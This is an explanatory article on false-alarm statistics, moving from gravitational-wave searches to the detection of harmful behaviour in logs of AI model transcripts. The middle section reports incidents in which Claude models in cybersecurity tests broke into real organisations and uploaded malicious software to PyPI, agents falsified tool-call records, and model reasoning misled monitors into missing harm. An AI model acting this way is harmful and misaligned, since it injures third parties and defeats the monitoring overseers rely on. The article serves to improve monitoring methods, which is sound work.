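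A strong candidate arrived on 16 September 2010, at 06:42:19 UTC according to the *blind_injection* entry in GWOSC's public data archive. The searchers alerted other observatories, and Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report* reports that robotic telescopes in the southern hemisphere and the Swift X-ray satellite photographed the sky over the following days. An analyst recalled in Nautilus that the team named the event the Big Dog because they had mistakenly placed it in the constellation Canis Major.

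The searchers calculated a false-alarm rate below one in 7,000 years for the signal, known as the Big Dog, and wrote a paper. On 14 March 2011, at a joint meeting of the collaborations, Jay Marx of LIGO opened the envelope and told them that the signal had been planted. That didn't make the false-alarm rate wrong, because the rate measures only how often noise would produce a signal like it.

One blind injection is nearly useless for measuring recall, because a search with only 5% recall would still find a single planted signal one time in 20. The exercise instead tested everything that happens after a search finds something. According to slides from LIGO (2017), it countered confirmation bias, because the possibility of a fake gave every analyst a reason to doubt what they already believed.

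It also showed that analysts disagreed about whether to remove a candidate's own triggers from the background in the calculation. Capano and colleagues designed their simulations to settle the question, and had the results before the first real detection in 2015.

### Working out p_astro

The probability that a candidate is real, p_astro, is one minus the local false discovery rate. The methods paper for *GWTC-5.0* calculates it from the rates of signals and noise at the candidate's score $x$, in a formula equivalent to

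$$p_{\text{astro}}(x) = \left[1+\frac{R_N\,b(x)}{R_S\,f(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

Here $R_S$ and $R_N$ are the total rates of candidates from signals and from noise, and $f$ and $b$ are the respective distributions of their scores. PyCBC estimates the noise terms mostly from time shifts and $f$ from injections. It has to estimate $R_S$ from the detections and a model of which mergers occur.

In an invented search, the expected yearly counts near a score of 8 are 50 signals and 10 noise candidates per unit of score. A signal's score is inversely proportional to its distance, so the number of signals above a given score falls as the inverse cube of that score, and the number per unit of score falls as the inverse fourth power. The number of noise candidates falls much faster, by a factor of about 400 for each one-point increase in score.

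| | Marginal candidate | Strong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 8 | 10 |
| Signals per year, per unit of score | 50 | 20 |
| Noise candidates per year, per unit of score | 10 | 0.00006 |
| False-alarm rate | 1.7 a year | 1 in about 100,000 years |
| p_astro | 0.83 | 0.999997 |
| p_astro if signals are ten times rarer | 0.33 | 0.99997 |

The last row shows why the assumed signal rate matters. If signals are ten times rarer, both false-alarm rates stay the same, but the marginal candidate goes from probably real to probably noise. The strong candidate's probability of being real barely changes.

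The invented numbers are close to real ones. *GWTC-5.0* lists one GstLAL candidate with a false-alarm rate of 1.8 a year and a p_astro of 0.84, and another with a false-alarm rate of 10 a year and a p_astro of 0.51. The second candidate is about as likely as not to be real, even though noise could match it ten times a year, because signals are about as common as noise at that score.

Errors in the signal terms can be large. According to the methods paper, GstLAL's earlier results used a wrong normalisation, and correcting it multiplied the odds of a signal by about 3.6. A change of that size raises a p_astro from 0.50 to 0.78, and it raises a p_astro of 0.22 to just over 0.50, which is enough to put a candidate in the catalogue.

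False-alarm rates depend partly on assumptions about signals. PyCBC's ranking favours masses like those of known mergers, and MBTA now ranks candidates by p_astro, the estimated probability that a candidate is astrophysical. These assumptions affect which candidates and noise events rank highly, but the rate still measures only how often noise would rank at least as high as a given candidate.

Even within one program, candidates with similar false-alarm rates can have quite different probabilities of astrophysical origin (p_astro). PyCBC gave a candidate from January 2025, when only Hanford was observing, a false-alarm rate of 1.4 a year and a p_astro above 0.99. It gave a candidate from June 2024, when Livingston and Virgo were observing, a rate of 1.7 a year and a p_astro of 0.61. This can happen because PyCBC estimates the signal and noise distributions separately for different combinations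 of detectors.

### What the latest catalogue contains

*GWTC-5.0* adds candidates from the part of the run between 10 April 2024 and 28 January 2025, and from four days of testing just before it. In *GWTC-4.0*, Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025) applied the same thresholds to the previous part of the run.

| | May 2023 to January 2024 | April 2024 to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below two false alarms a day in at least one program | 1,382 | 1,886 |
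| p_astro of at least 0.5 in at least one program | 128 | 161 |
| Also below one false alarm a year, with detailed analysis | 86 | 104 |

The last figure for the newer run leaves out one strong candidate from the test period because the searchers lacked detailed calibration information for it.

The other 1,725 candidates in the newer run are weaker and mostly noise, but about 32 of them (1.9%) should be real. To get this estimate, the searchers added up each program's p_astro values below 0.5, used the injections to scale up each total to allow for signals that the program missed and another found, and then averaged the four results. Nobody has checked these candidates individually for instrumental causes.

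The size of the list gives a rough check on the false-alarm rates. At least two detectors were observing for about 70% of the run, or roughly 205 days. If the four programs each produced two false alarms a day and never picked out the same noise, they would produce about 1,640. Subtracting the expected signals from the catalogue leaves about 1,700 entries. The agreement is partly luck, since the programs didn't all search the same data and do sometimes pick out the same noise. The check also tests only the rates given to the weakest candidates, so a rate of one in 100,000 years could still be badly wrong.

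The catalogue also gives a purity (the share of candidates that are real) of about 0.879 for its 104 strongest candidates. If that were right, 12 or 13 of them would be noise. But four programs, each limited to one false alarm a year, should produce at most about three false alarms in a run of less than ten months.

The published p_astro values don't support a purity of 0.879 for the 104 candidates either. Averaging each candidate's highest value gives an expected purity of about 99% for the strongest candidates and 89% for all 161. The 0.879 figure therefore probably describes all 161, and at least 97% of the 104 are probably real.

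The population study used a similar calculation for all the runs since 2015. It multiplied the limit of one false alarm a year by the time each program had searched, and added the results. This gave about 9.6 noise candidates among 267, a purity of 96%.

### How far the programs disagree

A candidate enters the main list if at least one program gives it a p_astro of 0.5 or more. Of the 161 candidates on the list, 126 met this threshold in PyCBC, 121 in GstLAL, 100 in MBTA and 64 in cWB. Only 53 met it in all four programs, and 49 met it in just one.

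Differences in coverage explain some of this. cWB looks for bursts of power that agree between detectors, without using templates. For this catalogue it searched only joint data from Hanford and Livingston, so it couldn't find anything that arrived while either was off. But the three programs that use templates still agreed on only about half of the candidates (82).

In other cases the programs found the same event but gave it very different false-alarm rates. PyCBC gave a candidate from 16 January 2025 a rate of one per eight years and a p_astro above 0.99, while MBTA gave it a rate of 240 a year and a p_astro of 0.03. For a candidate seen by Livingston and Virgo in July 2024, GstLAL's rate was below one in 100,000 years and PyCBC's was 3.5 a year, at least 350,000 times higher. GstLAL also gave a rate below one in 100,000 years to a candidate from December 2024 that no other program found.

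Such disagreement doesn't prove that any one program is badly calibrated. Each bases its probability on its own measurements, so the programs can disagree about a candidate and still all be right on average, like weather forecasters with different instruments. But choosing the highest of the four values for each candidate would make a list look purer than it is, even if every program were perfectly calibrated.

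Choosing the lowest of four false-alarm rates introduces a look-elsewhere effect. *GWTC-5.0* does not correct its rates for this or combine them, according to its methods paper. One candidate from June 2024 qualified as strong because MBTA gave it a rate of 0.56 a year and PyCBC gave it 0.91, although the other two programs gave it 34 and 51. The most cautious correction, multiplying the lowest rate by four, would raise it to 2.2 a year, above the limit.

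Correcting for a trials factor of four has the same effect as lowering the limit from one false alarm a year to one every four years. In the population study, 94 of the 104 candidates meet the lower limit, so the other ten count as strong only because the catalogue leaves out the correction. The true trials factor is probably less than four, because the programs search much the same data and some of their false alarms must coincide.

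The study uses the lower limit for any analysis that includes neutron stars. Over all runs, this cuts the list from 267 candidates to 242 and the expected number of noise candidates from 9.6 to 2.4, so about 18 of the 25 removed candidates are probably real.

### Live alerts and retractions

Unlike the catalogue, the live searches correct for running several programs. Five programs searched the data as they arrived and reported 1,820 candidates with false-alarm rates below two per day. After correction by this trials factor, 114 of them had rates below one per 30 days, and the collaboration announced these as significant.

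It later retracted nine. Three came from early-warning searches, which try to detect a merger before it happens, and had no counterpart in the full searches. The other six were significant in only one program. None of the nine appeared in the later full analysis with a false-alarm rate below two a day.

Of the remaining 105 alerts, 94 reached the catalogue's strongest group. *GWTC-5.0* names ten of the other 11. Five of those ten are still more likely real than not, and five, including S240422ed, now look like noise. Adding the nine retractions gives at least 14 probable false alarms.

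A limit of one per 30 days allows about ten false alarms in a run of 293 days, and fewer if the detectors were off for some of it. Chance alone would produce 14 or more about one time in seven when the average is ten, so this isn't strong evidence that the live rates were too low. However, GstLAL accounted for four of the five alerts that faded.

The live searches missed few strong signals. The full analysis found 23 candidates with a p_astro of at least 0.5 that the live searches hadn't reported, but only three had a false-alarm rate below one per year.

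### What a second threshold changes

Before *GWTC-4.0*, searchers chose candidates for detailed analysis by p_astro alone. *GWTC-4.0* added the limit of one false alarm a year, partly because the programs calculate p_astro in different ways. In both parts of the latest run, every candidate that met the new limit also had a p_astro of at least 0.5, so in practice the limit just makes the test stricter.

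In the newer data, the limit removes 56 of the 161 candidates. Adding up the highest p_astro value for each removed candidate gives about 39, so the limit excludes roughly 39 real signals and 17 noise candidates. This is reasonable for a study that noise would distort, but it discards too many real signals for one that needs as many mergers as possible.

*Lurkers at the Threshold* (Williams and Williams, 2026) examined the 42 candidates that the same limit had excluded from detailed analysis in *GWTC-4.0*. The programs' results for these candidates differed even more than usual. Of the 42, 33 were found by more than one program, but none of these had a p_astro of at least 0.5 in every program that found it. When at least two template programs found the same candidate, the false-alarm rates they gave it typically differed by a factor of 24, and by as much as 600.

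The researchers fitted a merger model to the public data around each candidate, to see whether the data gave usable estimates of properties such as mass and distance. This worked for 29 candidates and failed for 13. Of the 13, two were consistent with ordinary noise, five appeared to be glitches, and six gave results that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably.

The two noise cases had looked credible in the search, where PyCBC found them with SNRs of 9.0 and 8.4 and p_astro values of 0.74 and 0.54. In the new analysis, each had an SNR of 0.8. One of the glitches, which appeared only at Hanford, was much louder. Its SNR was 25.9 in the search and 32.3 in the new analysis, but the data around it contained repeated loud bursts at low frequencies.

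If the p_astro values are right, about 13.4 of the 42 candidates were noise, with 4.4 among the 13 that failed and 9 among the 29 that gave usable results. Nobody can tell which of the 29 are noise. The noise total is close to the number of failures only by coincidence, since a merger model can fit noise well enough to give a plausible mass, and a real signal from a very heavy pair can be too short to measure.

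Agreement between programs may be a better guide. Five of the nine candidates that only one program had found failed the new analysis, compared with eight of the other 33. Williams and Williams caution that they chose this comparison after seeing the results, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

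## Whether a log of model output can supply its own noise measurement

A person can read a flagged transcript to see what the model did, whereas nobody can go back to a weak gravitational-wave candidate and find out what it was. Whether someone searching transcripts still needs to measure the noise depends on what they want to claim.

### An event, a pattern or a rate

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests for cases where a model had reached the real internet. The model's task in these tests was to break into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

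A search like this can support three kinds of claim. It can show that an event happened, such as a Claude model uploading malicious software to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. It can suggest a pattern, such as newer models being more likely to stop once they realise that a target is real. And it can give a rate, such as two incidents per 100,000 runs.

Only the newest of the three models had stopped on realising that its target was real, but Anthropic warned against reading much into three isolated incidents. If age had no bearing on which model stopped, it would still have been the newest one time in three. In September, Anthropic reported that when it reran this model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

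The rate is even weaker. According to a commentary on the news site btw.media, the 141,006 runs differed in model, test, configuration, date and opportunity to do harm, and four of the six affected runs had reached the same organisation. The search also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August and found to contain a fourth incident.

Neither problem casts doubt on the upload to PyPI. Dubois and colleagues similarly write in their guide to log analysis that a team can sometimes act on a flag without formal statistics, but that a general claim about how a model behaves needs a baseline for comparison and a systematic analysis.

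### Why a confirmed event needs no trials factor

A trials factor corrects for the chance that noise produced the evidence. For a gravitational-wave candidate, the evidence is the detector data that the search has already ranked. In a log, the judge's score can serve merely to decide which transcripts somebody checks, and the check then supplies new evidence. Suppose a log has $N$ harmless transcripts, the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of them, and a share $v$ of those flags wrongly pass the check. The expected number of false events that the search confirms is

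$$N \times f \times v$$

The formula still includes the number of looks, but $v$ can be practically zero. The package Claude uploaded was on PyPI for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. A harmless transcript can't put a package on a public registry, so it doesn't matter whether Anthropic found this run first or after reading 141,005 others. This is an inference from the formula, not a published result, but it is hard to see where it would fail for an event like this one.

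The check is strongest when it uses records from outside the transcript, because transcripts can be wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which covers a separate incident at OpenAI, found that agents had falsified some tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts examined. A searcher also can't rely on victims to report the harm. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the break-in.

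### When reading doesn't settle the question

One person reading the 300,000 falsely flagged transcripts in the hypothetical log of 300 million, at ten minutes each, would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Ten minutes is optimistic for agent transcripts, since each run in Anthropic's incidents contained between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

Developers therefore use software to decide what people read. NIST, the US standards agency, expects evaluators to keep combining automated sorting with manual inspection. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and that about 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers. Many of the 1,000 were deliberate tests by staff. A team can read 1,000 transcripts, but only because the alert threshold has already excluded nearly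 all the others. Reviewers can therefore confirm that flagged events are real, but they can't tell how many real events scored too low to be flagged.

Some acts are also ambiguous, even to a careful reader. Researchers usually measure agreement between readers with a statistic such as kappa, which is 0 if the readers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, had people answer four yes-or-no questions about each conversation. On the 53 conversations that two people rated, they gave the same answer 68% of the time. Chance would have produced about 56% agreement, so kappa was only 0.27.

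Some of the disagreement in that study was about definitions. One question was whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The automated scorer counted any such offer, while the human readers stopped counting once the other agent had rejected the proposal. Both definitions are reasonable, but they give different event counts for the same text.

*DelegationBench* (2026) asked three annotators how an agent should respond in 156 scenarios. Even on the simple question of whether the agent should go ahead, pairs of annotators agreed only 74% to 80% of the time. One annotator chose refusal 12 times and another chose it five times. The third reported the highest confidence on all but one scenario, yet chose the same response as each of the others only about two-thirds of the time.

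Annotators agree much more when the questions are concrete. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators classified each of 2,264 actions by computer-use agents as aligned or as one of three defined kinds of misalignment. Their kappa was 0.84.

When a harm is ambiguous, $v$ may be well above zero. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 10% of the false flags (an invented figure), review would reduce 300,000 false flags only tenfold, to 30,000 false events. The size of the log would then matter again.

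Claims about intent are harder to check than claims about acts. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It based this on the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described them as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew the claim in September, saying it should not have relied solely on the model's stated beliefs. By then it had edited the transcript of the PyPI incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, and found that the model continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were also much more likely to recognise a real system when shown each tool result on its own.

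The upload was as certain in September as in July, but the explanation for it had changed from a mistaken belief to biased reasoning and recklessness. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language, recommends that researchers rely less on anecdotes, use control conditions and avoid unwarranted language about mental states. Anthropic's edited transcripts are such a control condition, and they provided evidence that rereading the original could not.

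So patterns, rates and ambiguous harms still need a measurement of the noise. Astronomers measure it with time shifts, but what could replace time shifts in a log?

### Two judges aren't two detectors

Running two judges and keeping only the transcripts that both flag looks like requiring two detectors to agree. If each judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts and their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless transcript once in 10,000. But distant detectors share little noise, while both judges read the same text. A novelist's question about poison looks alarming to both. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong is

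$$f^2+\rho f(1-f)$$

With $f = 1\%$ and $\rho = 0.5$, about one in 200 harmless transcripts would be wrongly flagged by both judges. In a million harmless transcripts, that is about 5,000, compared with 100 if the judges were independent.

A time shift would not reveal errors that the two judges make together. The equivalent in a log is to pair the first judge's score for one transcript with the second judge's score for a different one. The two scores then no longer share the text that causes the joint errors, so the pairs would agree by accident once in 10,000, however correlated the judges' errors are. The searcher would underestimate the background by a factor of 50. Time shifts cannot measure the effect of shared disturbances, which are probably rare between detectors but are the main source of error for two judges.

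Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these correlations. Each judge saw two answers to a prompt and had to pick the better one, according to trusted labels. Ten judges built from five openly available models had an average error correlation of 0.21. The effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

which gives about 3.5 for the ten.

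Better models did worse on this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. These figures come from choosing between answers and may not apply exactly to flagging harm, but on a dataset of safety comparisons, the correlation for these three models was 0.60.

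At a fixed correlation $\rho$, correlated errors matter more as the judges get more accurate. If each judge errs at rate $f$, both err together $1+\rho(1-f)/f$ times as often as they would if their errors were independent. With $\rho = 0.5$, this ratio is about 7 when each judge errs 8% of the time, 50 at 1% and 500 at 0.1%. Searches for rare harms need very low error rates, so assuming independence would overstate the benefit of a second judge most in those searches.

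It isn't clear how to find judges that err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found that choosing models from different companies made almost no difference among the strongest models. Pairing a strong model with a weak one helped more, lowering the average correlation to 0.07. Even with that correlation, two judges with 1% error rates would both raise a false flag in about one case in 1,300, nearly eight times the rate for independent judges.

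A different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster decision models and found the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading, shared training and disagreement among the human raters, but its data couldn't show which were responsible.

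The text can also mislead any judge that relies on it. Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents and found that those that read the model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI upload, because they accepted the model's argument that the environment was a simulation. Monitors that Anthropic had built to block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

A record that doesn't come from the model's text, such as a network log, would be a better match for a second detector. A searcher could compare each flagged break-in with the machine's outgoing traffic at that moment, then do a real time shift by comparing it with traffic from a different day to see how often the two match by accident. This suggestion is based on analogy, and it could work only for harms that leave a trace in the second record.

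### Logs from places where the harm can't happen

Another way to measure noise is to collect data where there can be no signal. Astronomers can't do this for gravitational waves, but they can in some other searches. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, mention searches for dust around other stars that estimate noise from images without the objects being sought. They also describe a search for faint galaxies, which appear as bright spots. Noise in those data is roughly as likely to produce a dark spot as a bright one, so the searchers inverted the brightness of the dark spots and used them as examples of noise.

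Text has no such symmetry, because a harmful request has no sign-reversed counterpart. But a developer could collect transcripts from settings where the harm is impossible. For example, a model without access to a file system can't delete a user's files, and a model in a sealed test environment can't attack a real company. If a judge flags one of these transcripts for that harm, the flag is a false alarm, and nobody needs to read the transcript to confirm it.

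Transcripts from a setting where the harm is impossible can serve as a noise sample only under two conditions. First, the setting must actually rule out the harm. Anthropic's incidents happened in environments that everyone involved had believed were sealed, so a developer who used those runs as examples of harmless behaviour would have put the worst break-ins into the noise sample. Second, the transcripts must resemble those in the main log. An agent without a file system never writes about deleting files, so its transcripts contain none of the harmless deletions that a judge is most likely to misread.

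People can check transcripts by hand instead. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, has published MALT, a dataset of manually reviewed agent runs. Some show behaviour such as cheating on a test or deliberately underperforming, and a large collection of confirmed harmless runs serves as a control. All the runs come from METR's own test tasks, so they would be a reasonable reference set for similar tests but a doubtful one for customers' conversations.

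### Ranking a transcript against harmless ones

A reference set lets a searcher calculate p-values without assuming a bell curve or any other shape for the noise. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the standard method. The judge scores $n$ harmless reference transcripts and then the new one. If a higher score means more suspicious, the conformal p-value of a transcript with score $s$ is

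$$p = \frac{1+\text{number of reference scores} \ge s}{n+1}$$

With 999 reference transcripts, four of which score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The formula works because a harmless transcript from the same source as the references is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. As in PyCBC's formula, the added 1 keeps the result above zero, and the smallest possible p-value with $n$ references is $1/(n+1)$.

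Because of that minimum, strict corrections need a very large number of reference transcripts. Anthropic later widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. To keep the chance of any false result in a search that size below 5%, Bonferroni requires a p-value of about one in 10 billion, and a p-value that small requires about 10 billion reference transcripts. That is about 20 times the size of the log, and people would have to know that every one of them was harmless.

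Gravitational-wave searches avoid this problem because time shifts combine the same triggers in millions of ways. A harmless transcript supplies only one score, which can't be recombined with anything.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all the reference sets a developer might have drawn, but a developer usually draws one and keeps using it. With 1,000 reference transcripts and a threshold of 1%, the true false-positive rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. A developer who drew an unlucky set would get too many false alarms every day until someone replaced it. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter guarantee that holds for at least 90% of reference sets, but it raises the smallest possible p-value to about $4.6/n$, so the Bonferroni search would need about 44 billion reference transcripts.

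Filtering the log first doesn't reduce the total number of reference transcripts needed. Suppose a keyword search discards 99.9% of harmless transcripts, leaving the judge a thousandth as many to test. The reference transcripts must go through the same filter, which will discard 99.9% of them too. The searcher still has to start with 10 billion, although people would need to check only the 10 million that remain. Astronomers likewise require the background to go through every step of the real search.

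### What FDR control changes

Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) needs far fewer references if there are many harmful transcripts to find. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg rule still works, on average, with conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same reference set. If the scores in that set happen to be low, every p-value in the log comes out too small, but the rule tolerates this kind of positive dependence.

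Recall that the rule allows the result at rank $k$ a p-value of up to $k\alpha/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests and $\alpha$ is the permitted FDR. If $k$ harmful transcripts all outrank the whole reference set, each has a p-value of about $1/n$. They pass if

$$n \ge \frac{m}{\alpha k}$$

Mary and Roquain derived this as the approximate size at which a reference set becomes nearly as good as knowing the noise distribution exactly, and their simulations agreed with it. For 481 million transcripts and an FDR of 5%, it gives these sizes:

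| Harmful transcripts that stand out | Reference transcripts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 billion |
| 10 | 960 million |
| 100 | 96 million |
| 1,000 | 9.6 million |
| 10,000 | 960,000 |

For a single harmful transcript, FDR control needs no fewer references than Bonferroni. Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs, which would still require about 1.4 billion references. The method is practical only for harms that occur thousands of times in the log, and a developer is likely to notice many of those without it.

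The judge must also rarely score harmless transcripts as high as harmful ones. In the row for 1,000 harmful transcripts, this can happen with no more than about one harmless transcript in 10 million. If the judge in the invented log gives its top score to one harmless transcript in 1,000, no p-value will be much below 0.1%, however large the reference set.

Mary and Roquain also proved that when there are far fewer references than tests, no procedure that uses only the scores and the reference set can always control the FDR and still find nearly as much as a searcher who knew the noise distribution. With so few references, a developer who wants to do better needs other information, such as the outside records that confirmed the PyPI upload.

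### Harm hidden in the reference set

Large reference sets probably contain some unnoticed harm. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that this usually makes a search too cautious. Hidden harmful examples tend to score high, which raises the p-values of the harmful cases the searcher wants to find.

The researchers measured the effect on six collections of images, with ordinary photographs as the references and a small share of foreign images mixed in. They set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, then tried three ways of handling the mixture: keeping every image, deleting the N highest-scoring images, where N was the number of foreign images, and having someone label the 50 highest-scoring images and delete only the foreign ones.

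| Foreign images in the reference set | False positives, keeping everything | False positives, deleting the highest scores | False positives, labelling the top 50 | Extra detections with a clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 96% |

The last column compares using a perfectly clean set with keeping everything. At 5% contamination, the search found nearly twice as many foreign images with the clean set as with the full set. Deleting the highest scores without looking at them was worse than keeping everything, because it also removed ordinary photographs with high scores. Removing coincident triggers from a gravitational-wave background causes the same problem.

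Labelling the top 50 recovered most of the lost detections. Labelling a random 50 instead, to build a small clean set, produced no detections, because 50 references can't give a p-value below about 2%.

These experiments used a threshold of 1%, and a search for rare harms is much more sensitive to contamination. Suppose a developer draws 9.6 million references from a log in which one transcript in 100,000 (0.001%) is harmful. Unless someone removes them, about 96 of the references will be harmful. A typical harmful transcript in the rest of the log will outrank only half of those 96, so its p-value will be about one in 200,000. That is about 50 times the limit for a search with 1,000 harmful transcripts to find, so the search would miss it.

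Reading the top few hundred references would fix this in principle, but the proof for the labelling method doesn't cover that many labels. It requires the number of labels to be at most about $n$ times the p-value threshold, which here allows only one. In one of the experiments, the method still controlled false positives beyond that limit, but at a threshold of 2%.

Bashari and colleagues also note that hidden outliers can instead cause extra false alarms if they score lower than ordinary examples. A harmful transcript would score low if its reasoning convinced the judge that nothing was wrong. Including such transcripts in the reference set would make harmless transcripts appear to score lower than they really do, so more of them would be flagged by mistake.

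### Model updates and near-copies

Conformal p-values are valid only if the references and the harmless transcripts in the log come from the same distribution. Developers update their models often, and a new model may write longer answers, use more tools or discuss risks more openly. If 0.1% of the old model's harmless transcripts scored above the threshold and 0.3% of the new model's do, the number of false flags in a million harmless transcripts rises from 1,000 to 3,000. Someone who trusted the old reference set could easily conclude that the new model was doing more harm.

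Updating the judge has a similar effect but is easier to fix. Dubois and colleagues advise using the most recent and capable models as judges, and revalidating the whole scanner whenever its model changes. The developer can run the new judge on the old reference set, because a transcript that was harmless before is still harmless. When the monitored model changes, the references are out of date, and people have to check new ones.

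A log search could draw its references only from the current week, much as PyCBC's live search uses only recent noise. The references then couldn't outnumber the week's transcripts, which would limit how small the p-values could be. Bonferroni at 5% needs 20 times as many references as tests, so a reference set from the same week can never be large enough. Even if people could check the entire week's log for use as references, FDR control at 5% would need at least 20 harmful transcripts that stand out.

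Logs also contain many near-copies. Developers run the same test repeatedly, users resend the same prompt, and an agent that delegates part of its work may leave several records of one event. In Anthropic's search, the four runs that attacked the same organisation were all attempts at the same test. Each of the four break-ins was real, but counting them as independent events would overstate the evidence for any pattern.

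Repeated runs of the same task make a reference set look larger than it is. Suppose a set of 10 million transcripts consists of 10,000 tasks, each run 1,000 times. Its smallest p-value is nominally one in 10 million, but it covers only 10,000 tasks. If one harmless task in 50,000 looks alarming to the judge, there is about an 82% chance that the set contains no such task. Suppose it contains none, but a log of 481 million transcripts includes 1,000 runs of one. Each run outranks every reference transcript and gets a p-value of one in 10 million, which is just within the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for 1,000 results at an FDR of 5%. The rule would therefore report 1,000 false alarms.

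The proofs assume that harmless transcripts are independent, which excludes this case. Gravitational-wave searches handle repeated triggers by clustering them. The same approach should work here, keeping only the highest-scoring run of each task in both the log and the reference set. The invented set would then shrink to 10,000 references, and the smallest possible p-value would be about one in 10,000.

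## Controlled experiments on searches that choose their own hypotheses

All the corrections described so far need a list of what the search tested, such as a bank of templates or a set of harms. People who study logs often have no such list. They read some transcripts, or have an AI agent read them, notice something odd, and then test whether it is real. Particle physicists and AI researchers have both run experiments on such searches, in settings where they could check which findings were false.

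### Why nobody can count the trials

Suppose an analyst wants to know when a model cheats, and describes each transcript by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the user mentions a deadline or writes in French. A pattern can require a feature, forbid it or ignore it, which gives $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible patterns. After reading some of the transcripts, the analyst suspects that the model cheats more in French conversations that mention a deadline, and tests only that pattern on the same log. The effective number of trials is between one and 3.5 billion. It is more than one because different noise would have suggested a different pattern, and less than 3.5 billion because the patterns overlap heavily and nobody would have noticed most of them.

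Statisticians call this problem post-selection inference. Grosso and colleagues describe an old demonstration by David Freedman, who fitted a quantity using many variables unrelated to it. When he fitted it again using only the variables that had looked promising, they reliably appeared significant.

Shyamsundar, Smith and Szewc (2025) explain in *Unaccounted-for look-elsewhere effect in k-fold cross adaptive anomaly searches* that a local p-value is generally too small if the hypothesis was chosen using the data. The size of the error is hard to work out when a neural network selects the hypothesis. The trials factor of a classical bump search depends on the length of the range and the width of its fixed template, but a neural network can fit a fluctuation of any shape, anywhere in the data. Grosso and colleagues point out that the fineness of the detail it picks up depends on its architecture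 and training, and physicists can't simply set it.

### A detector that learns what to look for

In *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025) measured this effect for detectors that search particle collisions for anything unusual, without a theory of what it might be. The detector learns to tell the data from a comparison sample that contains only known physics. It then gives each collision a score, which is high if similar collisions are more common in the data than in the comparison sample. The physicist keeps the highest-scoring collisions and calculates a p-value for the number that come from the data.

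The first experiment, simple enough to follow by hand, used 25,000 points drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve. The search divided the plane into 25 squares and picked the one with the largest excess over expectation. P-values calculated from the same points were too small. With 25 independent squares, the smallest p-value would be 1% or lower in about 22% of runs on pure noise. When the chosen square was tested on newly drawn points, the p-values were correct.

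A neural network and a set of decision trees behaved in much the same way. The errors grew when the researchers moved to simulated collisions, with 120,000 each for the data and the comparison sample. They suggest this was because each collision had more measured features, which gave the noise more ways to fluctuate. In some runs with no signal, the calculated p-value was exactly 0. The formula they give would return 0 in ordinary computer arithmetic for any p-value below about $10^{-16}$, so these were probably false results beyond 8σ.

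Splitting the data in half, with one half for training and the other for testing, gave correct p-values every time. The cost was a weaker detector. Hein and colleagues measured a detector's strength by

$$\frac{\epsilon_S}{\sqrt{\epsilon_B}}$$

where $\epsilon_S$ is the share of signal collisions it keeps and $\epsilon_B$ is the share of ordinary ones. A detector that keeps 30% of the signal and 1% of the rest scores 3, so it makes a signal about three times as significant. When they planted signals in the data, detectors trained on all of it scored highest and those trained on half scored lowest.

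Two other remedies also had drawbacks. Early stopping, which ends a network's training before it starts to memorise noise, made the p-values more accurate, but these networks were the worst at finding signals. A network sometimes learned the signal only around its fortieth pass through the data, while early stopping usually restored a version from the first ten passes. The other remedy was to recalibrate by running the search many times without a signal and correcting each p-value to match how often it occurred. This could make training and testing on the same data the most sensitive option, but it failed for the decision trees and for the network without early stopping, because no correction can be fitted to p-values of 0.

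Hein and colleagues favour k-folding as a compromise. The physicist divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a detector on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been the test part once. All the data then count towards the result, and each detector uses 80% of them for training. The p-values needed only modest correction.

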